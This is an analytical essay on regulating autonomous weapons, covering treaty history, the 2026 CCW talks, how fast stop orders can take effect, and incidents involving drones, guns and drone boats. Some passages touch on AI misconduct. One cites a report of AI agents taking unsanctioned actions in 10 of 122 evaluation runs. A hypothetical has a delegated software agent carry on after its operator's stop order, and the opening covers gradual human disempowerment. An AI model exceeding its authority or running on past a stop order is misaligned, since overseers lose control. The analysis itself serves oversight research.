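Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of economies, cultures and states bit by bit as AI takes over their work, without any sudden seizure of power. They call this "gradual disempowerment". Governments have always needed soldiers, they argue, and soldiers can refuse orders. A government with automated forces would have less to fear from a mutiny or a popular revolt. Withdrawing those forces might then become harder because the people who wanted it would have less power to demand it.

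That prospect depends on far more automation than any army has today. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. War gives some reason to doubt steady progress, since each side works hard to make the other's machines fail.

Before a United Nations weapons conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition called for treaty negotiations. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, quoted Amnesty's Carolyn Horn as saying that talks should start "before these systems become entrenched in military practice". Her argument fits one half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to control the longer governments wait. The other half explains why governments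 hesitate, since acting early means accepting limits before they know how much harm the weapons will do.

### How far the argument goes

Most of the standard evidence for lock-in comes from civilian technology. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* cites the QWERTY keyboard and VHS video recorders as inferior products that won, though economists have long disputed the keyboard example. Page (2006) complained in *Path Dependence* that the term had come to mean almost any process in which someone could find increasing returns. A weapon that an army keeps simply because it works can easily be mislabeled as entrenched.

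An army also differs from the buyers in Arthur's model, who each choose for themselves. His 1983 paper opens with drivers on an island who settle on one side of the road, after which small inducements to individual drivers can't change the convention. A government can order everyone to change, as Sweden's did in 1967, when drivers moved from the left to the right in a single day. A defence minister can likewise order every brigade to give up a drone, so no brigade has to volunteer to go first. But the order can't produce experienced helicopter pilots, so lost skills are a more serious obstacle for an army than the lead in adoption that matters in Arthur's model.

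Collingridge thought technologies were hardest to correct when they had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the space shuttle. A $400 attack drone is nearly the opposite, because factories can change its design in weeks and an army uses up its stock quickly. The networks and targeting software behind it fit his description much better, so an army is more likely to get stuck with those than with any particular drone.

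An open software standard, like the one for the Air Force's new uncrewed jets, should make it easier to replace one autonomous program with another. For a faulty program, both *R* and *t* would be small, provided that the replacement was already tested and did not share the fault. But the standard would not bring back pilots, and by making programs easier to replace, it could make the Air Force more dependent on uncrewed jets in general.

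An army can also keep some of its old crewed units as a reserve. Suppose this would cut the cost of withdrawing the drones in year 10 from $3.66 billion to $400 million. If the $1 billion flaw appeared, the army would then save $600 million by withdrawing them. With a one in ten chance of the flaw, the reserve has an expected value of $60 million, or $6 million a year for ten years, which would not pay for many soldiers. An army that kept a reserve only for this purpose would be tempted to cut it. But an army whose enemy jams its links and hunts its drone crews needs some ability to fight without drones anyway. Covering a short disruption takes far fewer people than replacing the drones permanently, though.

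## The case for banning weapons that cannot be stopped

People who want a ban think a weapon should be legal to use only if people can stop it. An army that is free to choose will be tempted to do without the stop control whenever having one means fewer hits. A treaty could take that choice away from both sides at once. Governments have already accepted this idea for some weapons. Since 1907, treaties have required certain mines and torpedoes to become harmless automatically. The United States, Russia and Israel have joined one of those treaties, though all three oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

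### Mines that must become harmless

A contact mine is about the simplest weapon that attacks without further orders. A navy lays it, and it explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 drifted off the coast of China long after the fighting ended, and a Chinese delegate told the 1907 Hague peace conference that they had killed 500 to 600 of his countrymen.

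The conference responded with Hague Convention VIII. In the English text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the convention forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless they are built to "become harmless one hour at most" after the navy loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss. The one-hour rule works much like lost-link behaviour, because the hour starts when control ends. It still leaves some danger, since a mine in a 4 km/h current can drift four kilometres before it becomes harmless.

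*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty's history, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. One reason is that it binds the countries in a war only if all of them have joined it. It also covers only contact mines, not modern "influence" mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise. The study still finds that the convention influenced customary law, the rules that bind countries through general practice. Even so, in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Turkish and Romanian navy divers had to destroy mines drifting in the Black Sea. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for them.

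In 1996 governments agreed on Amended Protocol II, which covers mines on land and limits how many may stay active. It forbids armies to scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery if more than 10 per cent would fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disarms it, such as a battery that runs flat, so that after 120 days "no more than one in one thousand activated mines will function as a mine". If 100 out of 1,000 mines survived the first 30 days, the backups would have to disarm at least 99 of them.

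Self-destructing mines can fail more often in the field than in tests. American forces scattered about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon's test results implied that about a dozen would fail, but federal auditors reported in 2002 that a clearance contractor had found well over a thousand. That is one or two per cent of the total, well below the 10 per cent that the protocol later allowed, though the contractor worked in only part of the battlefield. In the current war, people have found small "petal" mines scattered over Ukrainian towns. Some versions have no self-destruct mechanism. Russia and Ukraine, both parties to the protocol, again accuse each other of using them.

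Many governments decided that self-destruction was not enough, and in 1997 they agreed a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which are shells and bombs that scatter smaller explosives, is closer to the problem of autonomous weapons. It bans these weapons but exempts a munition that carries fewer than ten explosives if each one weighs more than 4 kg, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. Some artillery shells of this kind release explosives that search for a tank as they fall. The treaty therefore already allows a weapon that finds its own target, partly because the weapon can't stay dangerous for long. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the 2008 treaty.

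This record is good evidence that diplomats can write a rule requiring weapons to be stoppable and that engineers can meet it, but weaker evidence that armies will obey the rule in a war they might lose.

### An approval that goes out of date

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, already requires a commander to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If nobody can contact a weapon after launch, a commander who learns that a school bus has stopped beside the target cannot stop the attack. Supporters of a ban can argue that choosing such a weapon escapes the duty in advance.

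Artillery shells are legal even though nobody can recall them either, but a shell lands within a minute or so on a spot that somebody chose. The risk that circumstances will change depends on how long the weapon is beyond recall. If civilians arrive in a target area at random, once every five hours on average, the chance that some arrive within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/5).

| Time beyond recall | Chance that civilians arrive |
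|---|---|
| 40 seconds (a shell in flight) | 0.2% |
| 8 minutes (the munition that keeps searching after its link fails at minute 12) | 2.6% |
| 20 minutes | 6.4% |
| 8 hours | 80% |

A bigger search area increases the risk to civilians because more people pass through it. If civilians arrived twice as often, the figure for 20 minutes would be about 12.5 per cent.

Opponents of a ban can fairly say that any legal limit would be arbitrary, because no natural threshold marks where a weapon becomes unacceptable. The one-hour rule of 1907 was arbitrary too, but arbitrary limits can be useful, as speed limits are. The most defensible ban would therefore allow a weapon only if a person can end its attack or if it ends the attack by itself within a short, fixed time. This would permit fire-and-forget missiles and most shells, but not a drone that searches for targets for hours and cannot receive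 an abort command.

### China's five conditions

The current talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including Amended Protocol II. In April 2018 China's delegation said at the talks that it wanted a new protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. It had issued a paper defining these weapons days earlier. According to Lawfare, one defining feature was "impossibility for termination", meaning that "once started there is no way to terminate the device".

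This ban seems narrower than the one the argument calls for, because the paper listed four features besides being impossible to stop: the weapon is lethal, no human is involved at any point in the task, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed people's expectations. A Chinese working paper published by the UN (2022) repeated the list and proposed that governments consider acting against weapons with all five features, using the protocol on blinding lasers as a model.

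Hardly any weapon has all five. Israel's Harpy dives on radar transmitters, so it does not kill regardless of the target, and nothing suggests that it learns in flight. A weapon that did kill regardless of the target would already be illegal, so banning it would add little. A designer could also escape the definition by fitting any off switch, even one that fails under enemy jamming. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes researchers who concluded that the definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for regulation. Chinese delegates told the researchers that they did not consider the definition narrow, given how fast the technology was advancing.

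China's proposal also covered only the use of these weapons. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) points out that on the day China announced the proposal, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Under a ban on use alone, China could build such swarms, train units to operate them and keep them in storage.

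China's termination condition would have been a serious proposal by itself, but it protects almost nobody as written, because the ban covers only weapons that also meet the other four conditions.

### What the Red Cross asks for

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limits the rest. Since 2021 it has asked for limits on how long such a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, and for enough human supervision that people can intervene and deactivate it in time.

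Its delegate told the UN talks that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly, according to an automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A time limit that works without a radio link could be part of that control. The delegate also pointed out that the draft rules set no maximum area or duration, and argued that governments should treat the listed measures as a minimum.

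The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for two additions to the draft. One would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon, but a tank remains a military object. By the earlier calculation, approval to attack a tank therefore goes out of date more slowly, though civilians can still walk up to it.

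The other addition would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by detecting people. A soldier can surrender or be wounded a second before the weapon strikes, after which it is illegal to attack him. Even a 40-second limit doesn't solve this problem, because the weapon itself would have to recognise the surrender. This is the ICRC's best argument for an outright ban on one kind of autonomous weapon, and it applies even if someone can switch the weapon off.

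### What the experts agreed in September

A group of government experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, spent three years writing "elements" of a possible agreement. Under the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), governments should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of "and/or", a weapon with a timer would comply even if nobody could call it off before the timer ran out. The clause sets no time limit, unlike the rules of 1907 and 1996, and its verb is "should". Another clause in the same list recommends limits on duration, area, types of target and number of attacks.

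Here is how China's definition and the December clause would apply to some of the weapons discussed so far.

| Weapon | China's definition | December 2025 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that comes down soon after losing its link | Not covered, because someone can stop it | Complies |
| Munition that ignores a lost link but disarms at minute 20 | Not covered, because it neither learns nor attacks everything | Complies, through its timer |
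| The same munition with no timer and no abort receiver | Not covered, for the same reasons | Does not comply |
| Last-mile drone that can only follow a target a person marked | Not covered, because a person chose the target | Probably does not apply |

The clause still had support in the final week of talks. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, urged governments to keep "the ability to deactivate or neutralize the autonomous weapon system", then in paragraph 36 of the draft.

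Some delegates resisted more demanding proposed wording that would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate objected that this implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and could not work in air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds. Israel's delegate said people could exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously.

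As with Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, though, requiring that people be able to stop the system is much less demanding than requiring them to approve every shot. A crew that mistakes an airliner for a missile can switch off its air-defence battery, even if it can't recall the interceptor already in the air. That interceptor also flies only briefly, and designers can make it destroy itself if it misses. A rule that required either a working way to stop the weapon or a short time limit would leave most air defences legal.

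Some governments also wanted the list of measures to stay optional. Canada's delegate said the measures should depend on context and were not "existing or cumulative obligations". Bangladesh's delegate objected that words such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options.

On 3 September the chairman removed a paragraph about making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. The December version said that governments "shall refrain" from all three and must destroy any such weapons they no longer need for training or for developing countermeasures. According to a second UN transcript, the chairman explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, with good reason, because a rule about use alone leaves in place the factories,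 stockpiles and trained units that make a weapon hard to withdraw.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Presenting it the following week, the chairman said the agreed elements include a requirement for "control and human judgment", with measures for putting it into practice. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting. Because of these changes, the earlier drafts show what most governments were willing to discuss, but not how strong the final deactivation clause is. The elements are not a treaty, and the report recommended only that November's Review Conference endorse them and decide what to do next.

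According to a third UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate said just before adoption that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### A definition that may miss the drones already in use

At the same meeting the chairman explained that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon counts as autonomous if a person gives it only a category of targets, such as tanks, and it finds and attacks them by itself. The definition treats a weapon differently if people have chosen a "specific group of targets" for it, and the chairman gave a particular formation as an example.

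This is very close to Tan's example of a swarm launched at a tank formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm can find tanks by itself, it probably counts as autonomous. If it can only pursue the formation that somebody picked, it may not, and any rule on deactivation would then not apply to it, even though the commander's reason for the attack has disappeared.

The same gap affects last-mile drones. Because a person marks the target, a drone that can only follow it probably falls outside the definition, although nobody can recall it in the final seconds. The danger is brief, so it is fair to give these drones low priority. But diplomats have organised the talks around who chooses the target, so a treaty could regulate a supervised ship's gun that a sailor can switch off while ignoring a guided drone that nobody can stop. A rule about stopping weapons would work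 better if it covered any weapon that remains impossible to recall for longer than a set time, whoever chose the target.

### The American case against a treaty

The United States argues that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. It is already illegal to use a weapon whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. On this view, a special treaty would add nothing for weapons that are already illegal to use. For other weapons, it might ban useful technology because of how it works, when the rules should depend on what it does to people.

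American officials add that autonomy can protect civilians. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States gave the example of mechanisms that make munitions destroy or deactivate themselves. It therefore agrees with campaigners that a timer is useful, but not that a treaty should require one.

The United States also argues that non-binding rules adapt faster. An American delegate proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021, and the declaration that Washington launched in 2023 follows the same approach. Governments can test and rewrite agreed good practice as the technology changes, while a treaty amendment takes another round of negotiation and generally binds only the countries that accept it. The 1907 convention, which never covered influence mines, supports this point. So does the slow pace of the CCW talks. After more than ten years, diplomats were still arguing over the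 definition of an autonomous weapon in September 2026. In that time, Ukraine and Russia had gone from experimenting with target-locking software to using it every day.

Russia takes a similar position on the law. Its delegate said in September that he saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of attacks, and that each state should decide for itself how to control them. Other critics of a treaty doubt that anyone could verify compliance.

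Campaigners accept that existing law applies, but argue that it sets general duties without specifying what a machine must be able to do. One government might decide that setting a search area before launch is enough control, and another that someone must be able to cancel the attack. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where, which makes it hard to judge an attack in advance. Governments also wrote special rules for mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, even though general law already applied to them.

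Flexible rules are easy for officials to weaken as well as improve. When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, it dropped its plain rule on lost communications links. Treaties can also accommodate technical change. Amended Protocol II set performance figures but let engineers use any fuze that met them, and it gave governments up to nine years to make some older mines comply.

The campaigners have the stronger argument on stop controls. The requirement that a weapon be harmless after a set time changes much more slowly than the software used to meet it. The American objection is stronger against a treaty that tries to define "human judgment" or "explainable" software, because those terms could mean something quite different in ten years.

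### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

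Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled during the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the final session ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference replaced it with "develop".

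The government experts now have until 2028 to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for negotiations. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the result "watered-down".

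Nakamitsu is right that the mandate goes further than the last one, under which the experts had to produce only elements of an agreement. But the countries that blocked a promise to negotiate this year can also block a binding text in 2028. By then, armed forces will have bought and deployed many more of these weapons.

Supporters of a ban could negotiate a separate treaty outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Governments that gave up on consensus wrote the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions among themselves. In a separate treaty, supporters could replace "and/or" with "and", set a time limit in minutes and restore the paragraph on stockpiles. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join, as they have not joined the mine and cluster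 munition treaties, so it would not bind their armies.

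## Whether a stop order arrives in time

A stop order protects people only if it takes effect before the weapon causes harm. Most of the available time may pass before anyone sends the order, although much of the argument about stop controls concerns the radio link and whether an enemy can jam it. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* therefore proposes timing the whole response, from detecting the problem to confirming that the order worked.

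### A time budget for three weapons

In three hypothetical cases, a weapon is about to hit the wrong target. In the first, a drone flying at 150 km/h has locked on to a civilian van 500 metres away, and its radio link still works. In the second, a ship's automatic close-in gun has started tracking a friendly aircraft that will be in range in five seconds. In the third, a loitering munition is spending an hour searching an area and choosing its own targets, and civilians have just moved in. The table gives rough guesses for the seven steps of a stop order and combines some of them.

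| Step | Drone | Ship's gun | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 4 s | 2 s | 10 min |
| Decide to stop | 3 s | 4 s | 1 min |
| Get authority | 0 s | 0 s | 4 min |
| Send, receive and authenticate | 1 s | 0.1 s | 5 s |
| Comply and become safe | 2.5 s | 0.4 s | 1 s |
| Total | 10.5 s | 6.5 s | About 15 min |
| Time left | 12 s | 5 s | 30 min on average |

The drone's operator stops the attack with 1.5 seconds to spare. Noticing the mistake takes longest, because the operator has to recognise from shaky video that the software is following the wrong vehicle. In the last 2.5 seconds, the drone banks at 45 degrees and turns far enough to miss the van by 30 metres. The steps after noticing take 6.5 seconds in total, so an operator who spots the mistake when the drone is less than about 270 metres from the van is too late. A five-second call to a superior would take longer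 than the 1.5 seconds to spare, so the operator needs the authority to break off the attack without asking.

The sailor supervising the Phalanx, a close-in gun on many American ships, would stop it a second and a half too late. The gun can fire 75 rounds a second, so it would fire more than 100 rounds before the order took effect. Deciding takes longest here, because the object might be a missile, and holding fire could then mean losing the ship. The crew would do better to take the gun out of automatic mode before friendly aircraft come near. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a practice target for it. Both crew members survived.

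The loitering munition could attack at any point in the hour, so a stop order may come too late. If it finds something to attack once every 30 minutes on average, the chance that it attacks before a 15-minute order takes effect is 1 − e^(−15/30), or 39 per cent. Most of the 15 minutes is spent noticing the civilians, because nobody is watching the area on a screen and a patrol's report has to reach headquarters. If the crew could stop the munition without asking permission, the chance would fall to 31 per cent. If somebody also watched the area and noticed the civilians within a minute, it would fall to about 6 per cent.

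In each case the machines need only a few seconds, but people are slow to give the stop order, so a faster radio would help little. The order still needs a way to reach the weapon.

### Drones that could not receive an order

The Russian operators who launched drones at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had several minutes to call them off but no way to do so. Hindustan Times reports that the station was 14 km from the front line, so a drone flying at 100 km/h would have needed more than eight minutes to reach it. About six drones flew in together, with cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.

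One of the drones failed to get round a building near the station and exploded, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think no person was flying the drones. None of them transmitted radio signals. The investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside Russian drones of the same type, the Molniya. They say they could read the terrain images the drones used to navigate and code for the kinds of target the drones were trained to recognise. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the July attack and says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May.

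There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but weaker evidence that it chose its own target. Some older drones also need no antenna, because they fly to preprogrammed coordinates (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The case for target selection therefore depends on the computer and its code. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were its own. But according to Meduza, the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so readers have to take the officials' word for what it contained.

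Nobody could have recalled the drone, whether it was searching for propane tanks or flying to fixed coordinates.

Even a working link might not have saved anyone. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. An operator who wanted to hit the station would probably have used the link to steer round the building. A stop control protects civilians only from mistakes that the attacker wants to avoid.

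The design also left the defenders with fewer ways to stop the attack. They had no link to jam, and jamming satellite navigation would probably not have helped much against a drone that followed landmarks. They had to shoot down each drone before it arrived.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Soldiers may have died in a similar way earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report, describes a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim about a test near Bakhmut two years before. According to the manufacturer, ten small drones flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The manufacturer has a commercial interest in the claim, and the test was a one-off.

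### Two seconds at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during training at Lohatla. The official findings point to a broken part, though writers on autonomous weapons often cite the accident as an early killing by a robot. The accident is still useful evidence on whether a stop order can arrive in time, because the gun started firing in the wrong direction with people beside it who wanted it to stop.

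Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the account that defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota gave parliament. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets up to 2 km away. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. It then swung fully to the left and fired along the line.

Accounts differ on how long the gun fired and how many shells it fired. Lekota said it fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), an early newspaper report, says the gun fired hundreds of shells until it had emptied both of its 250-round magazines, while an officer tried and failed to stop it.

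Guns of this type fire about 550 rounds a minute from each barrel, or roughly nine a second. In an eighth of a second, one barrel could fire about one shot. Firing 15 to 20 would take it around two seconds, so Lekota's number of shots fits Engelbrecht's duration better than Lekota's own. In two seconds, the soldiers could barely have noticed the gun turning. Emptying both magazines would have taken about 27 seconds, which might have given someone time to cut the power.

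Army-appointed investigators concluded that the cause was mechanical. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that a connection had broken between the lever for the gun's hand-operated drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. The investigators found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns. Lekota said that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The army's inquiry and a police investigation cleared the software.

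Richard Young, who ran a defence software company, thought there had been negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the available information suggested the gun's end-stops were missing. These would have kept the gun from turning outside a set arc and cut off its electrical and hydraulic power. Young was not part of the investigation, but his explanation is compatible with the official one, since a broken pin could explain why the gun swung and missing end-stops could explain why it kept going.

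The guns' firing mode may have mattered too. Lekota said that in electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within preset limits. That day the crews were using manual mode, in which a clamp is supposed to hold the barrel still. If the clamp was the only protection and a fault could defeat it, the gun needed a second safeguard. An end-stop suits this purpose because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fault, deciding what to do or asking for authority in time. The board of inquiry recommended redesigning the guns to make them safer to handle.

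### The US Navy's drone boats

People had much more time to react in two of the US Navy's drone-boat trials in 2025. In one, a boat moved when it should have stayed still, and in the other, a group of boats stopped when they shouldn't have.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command" that started its engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The Navy would not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

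The journalist Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the boat's autonomy mode. In that mode, the software tried to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, including the boat towing it. The boat sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side at the end of the rope. After capsizing the support boat, it turned back towards the captain in the water. Another captain put his boat between them, and a third boat picked the man up.

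The accident took about three minutes, far longer than a radio command needs. But the tow captain, who was in danger, had no way to take control of the uncrewed boat, and the operator who had sent the faulty command was on the dock. With a stop button, the captain could have acted within seconds. The first person to notice a problem should therefore be able to stop the machine, even if that person is not its operator.

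Afterwards, the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, which makes a similar fault easier to notice. Those three minutes could have been much worse with a loaded gun aboard. Manson writes that the people running the programme were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

The other trial, in May, was an attempt to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, quoting a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes boats rejecting their commands and automatically going idle. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen stopped. They drifted in the way of other vessels, and crews worked through the night until 9 a.m. to tow them ashore.

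Whether or not Anduril intended the idling as a failsafe, it worked as one. A boat that can't process its commands is usually safer with its engine idle than under way, and it stays afloat until help arrives. The idling ended the exercise and took up a night's work. In battle the consequences could be much worse, because an enemy who found a way to trigger the same response would have a group of motionless targets.

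The Navy said that the crews had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software was corrected and checked immediately. Anduril replied that large exercises are the right place to find such problems. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company as saying, apparently about the same trial, that engineers had fixed a software fault before testing resumed. Both views are reasonable. The boats failed in a fairly safe way, but a fault that makes them reject ordinary commands could also make them reject a stop order while they are moving.

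### Drones that cross borders

An aircraft cannot simply idle its engine when it loses its control link, so it has to go somewhere. In December 2017 the Indian army said that one of its drones had lost contact with ground control during a training flight and crossed the disputed border with China in the Sikkim area. Indian border guards asked their Chinese counterparts to help find it, and the Chinese gave them its location. China nevertheless accused India of violating its airspace. The two armies had spent about ten weeks that summer in a standoff at nearby Doklam.

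The Indian army blamed a technical problem but did not explain why the drone had not flown home by itself. A drone patrolling 10 km from a border at 150 km/h can reach it in four minutes, and flying straight ahead for two minutes in search of a signal would use up half that time. Near a border, a cautious designer would make the drone turn away before searching for the signal.

Lost-link behaviour can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and entered restricted airspace near Washington. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept it from following its return programme. Operators eventually restored the link and landed the helicopter. They had time to do so because it was flying slowly and carrying no weapons, whereas the Air Force might have shot down an armed jet in the same airspace.

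A drone can also get lost when its link works but its navigation does not. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that updates its position by recognising landmarks such as crossroads. If it loses satellite navigation, it can return home or continue through the jammed area until the signal comes back. Continuing makes the drone more useful in battle, but if it mistakes one crossroads for another near a border, it may end up over the wrong country.

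### Stopping a whole group

A drone boat that stops safely can still endanger the boats around it. In July 2025, a boat stalled unexpectedly during another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit its side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water, Reuters found. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the collision.

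Two rival companies had built the boats. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this accident and the one in June both involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. A stop order for a mixed group therefore has to work on every maker's machines, and those still moving have to be able to detect which others have stopped.

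Stopping every drone in a group is also much harder than stopping one. If each drone in a group of 50 has a 99 per cent chance of receiving and obeying a stop order, the chance that they all do is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. For a group of 200, like the swarm that one Chinese soldier reportedly controls, it is 13 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of stopping all 50, a commander would need each drone to be about 99.98 per cent reliable.

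Repeating a stop order helps when random interference, such as a burst of static, blocks the first attempt, but not while the drone is behind a hill or has the wrong key, because the second attempt will fail for the same reason as the first.

A stop order to a group also doesn't take full effect until the slowest drone responds. If 99 drones in 100 respond within a second and the other one takes 30 seconds, the average is about 1.3 seconds, but a group of 50 has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one slow drone. At 150 km/h, that drone flies another 1.25 km before it responds. Eurasia Review makes the general point that an average response time should never hide occasional delays that exceed a safety deadline.

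In a mesh network, the sequence in which drones stop also matters, because a relay that stops too early cuts off the drones beyond it. A relay should disarm its own warhead at once, pass the stop order on, and stay in the air until the drones beyond it have replied. In a chain of five drones, if each hop takes one second in each direction, the first drone has to wait eight seconds for the last one's reply.

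Even a confirmed stop may be incomplete if the system has already handed work to other software. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics program whose operator discovers unreliable data and withdraws the program's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen acknowledges the order, and the operator believes the system has stopped. But a software agent that the program had given part of the job keeps changing shipments through a separate service, past the deadline for cancelling them safely.

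The example is hypothetical, but targeting networks pass tasks along in much the same way. If a headquarters shuts down its targeting software a minute after sending a target's coordinates to an artillery battery, the battery will still fire unless somebody cancels the mission. To stop the whole attack, the headquarters needs an up-to-date list of the tasks it has handed out and a way to cancel each one.

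Such a list is less reliable when software exceeds its instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, according to Eurasia Review. To know whether everything has stopped, a commander therefore needs records that come from the systems carrying out the actions and are protected from the software that gave the orders.

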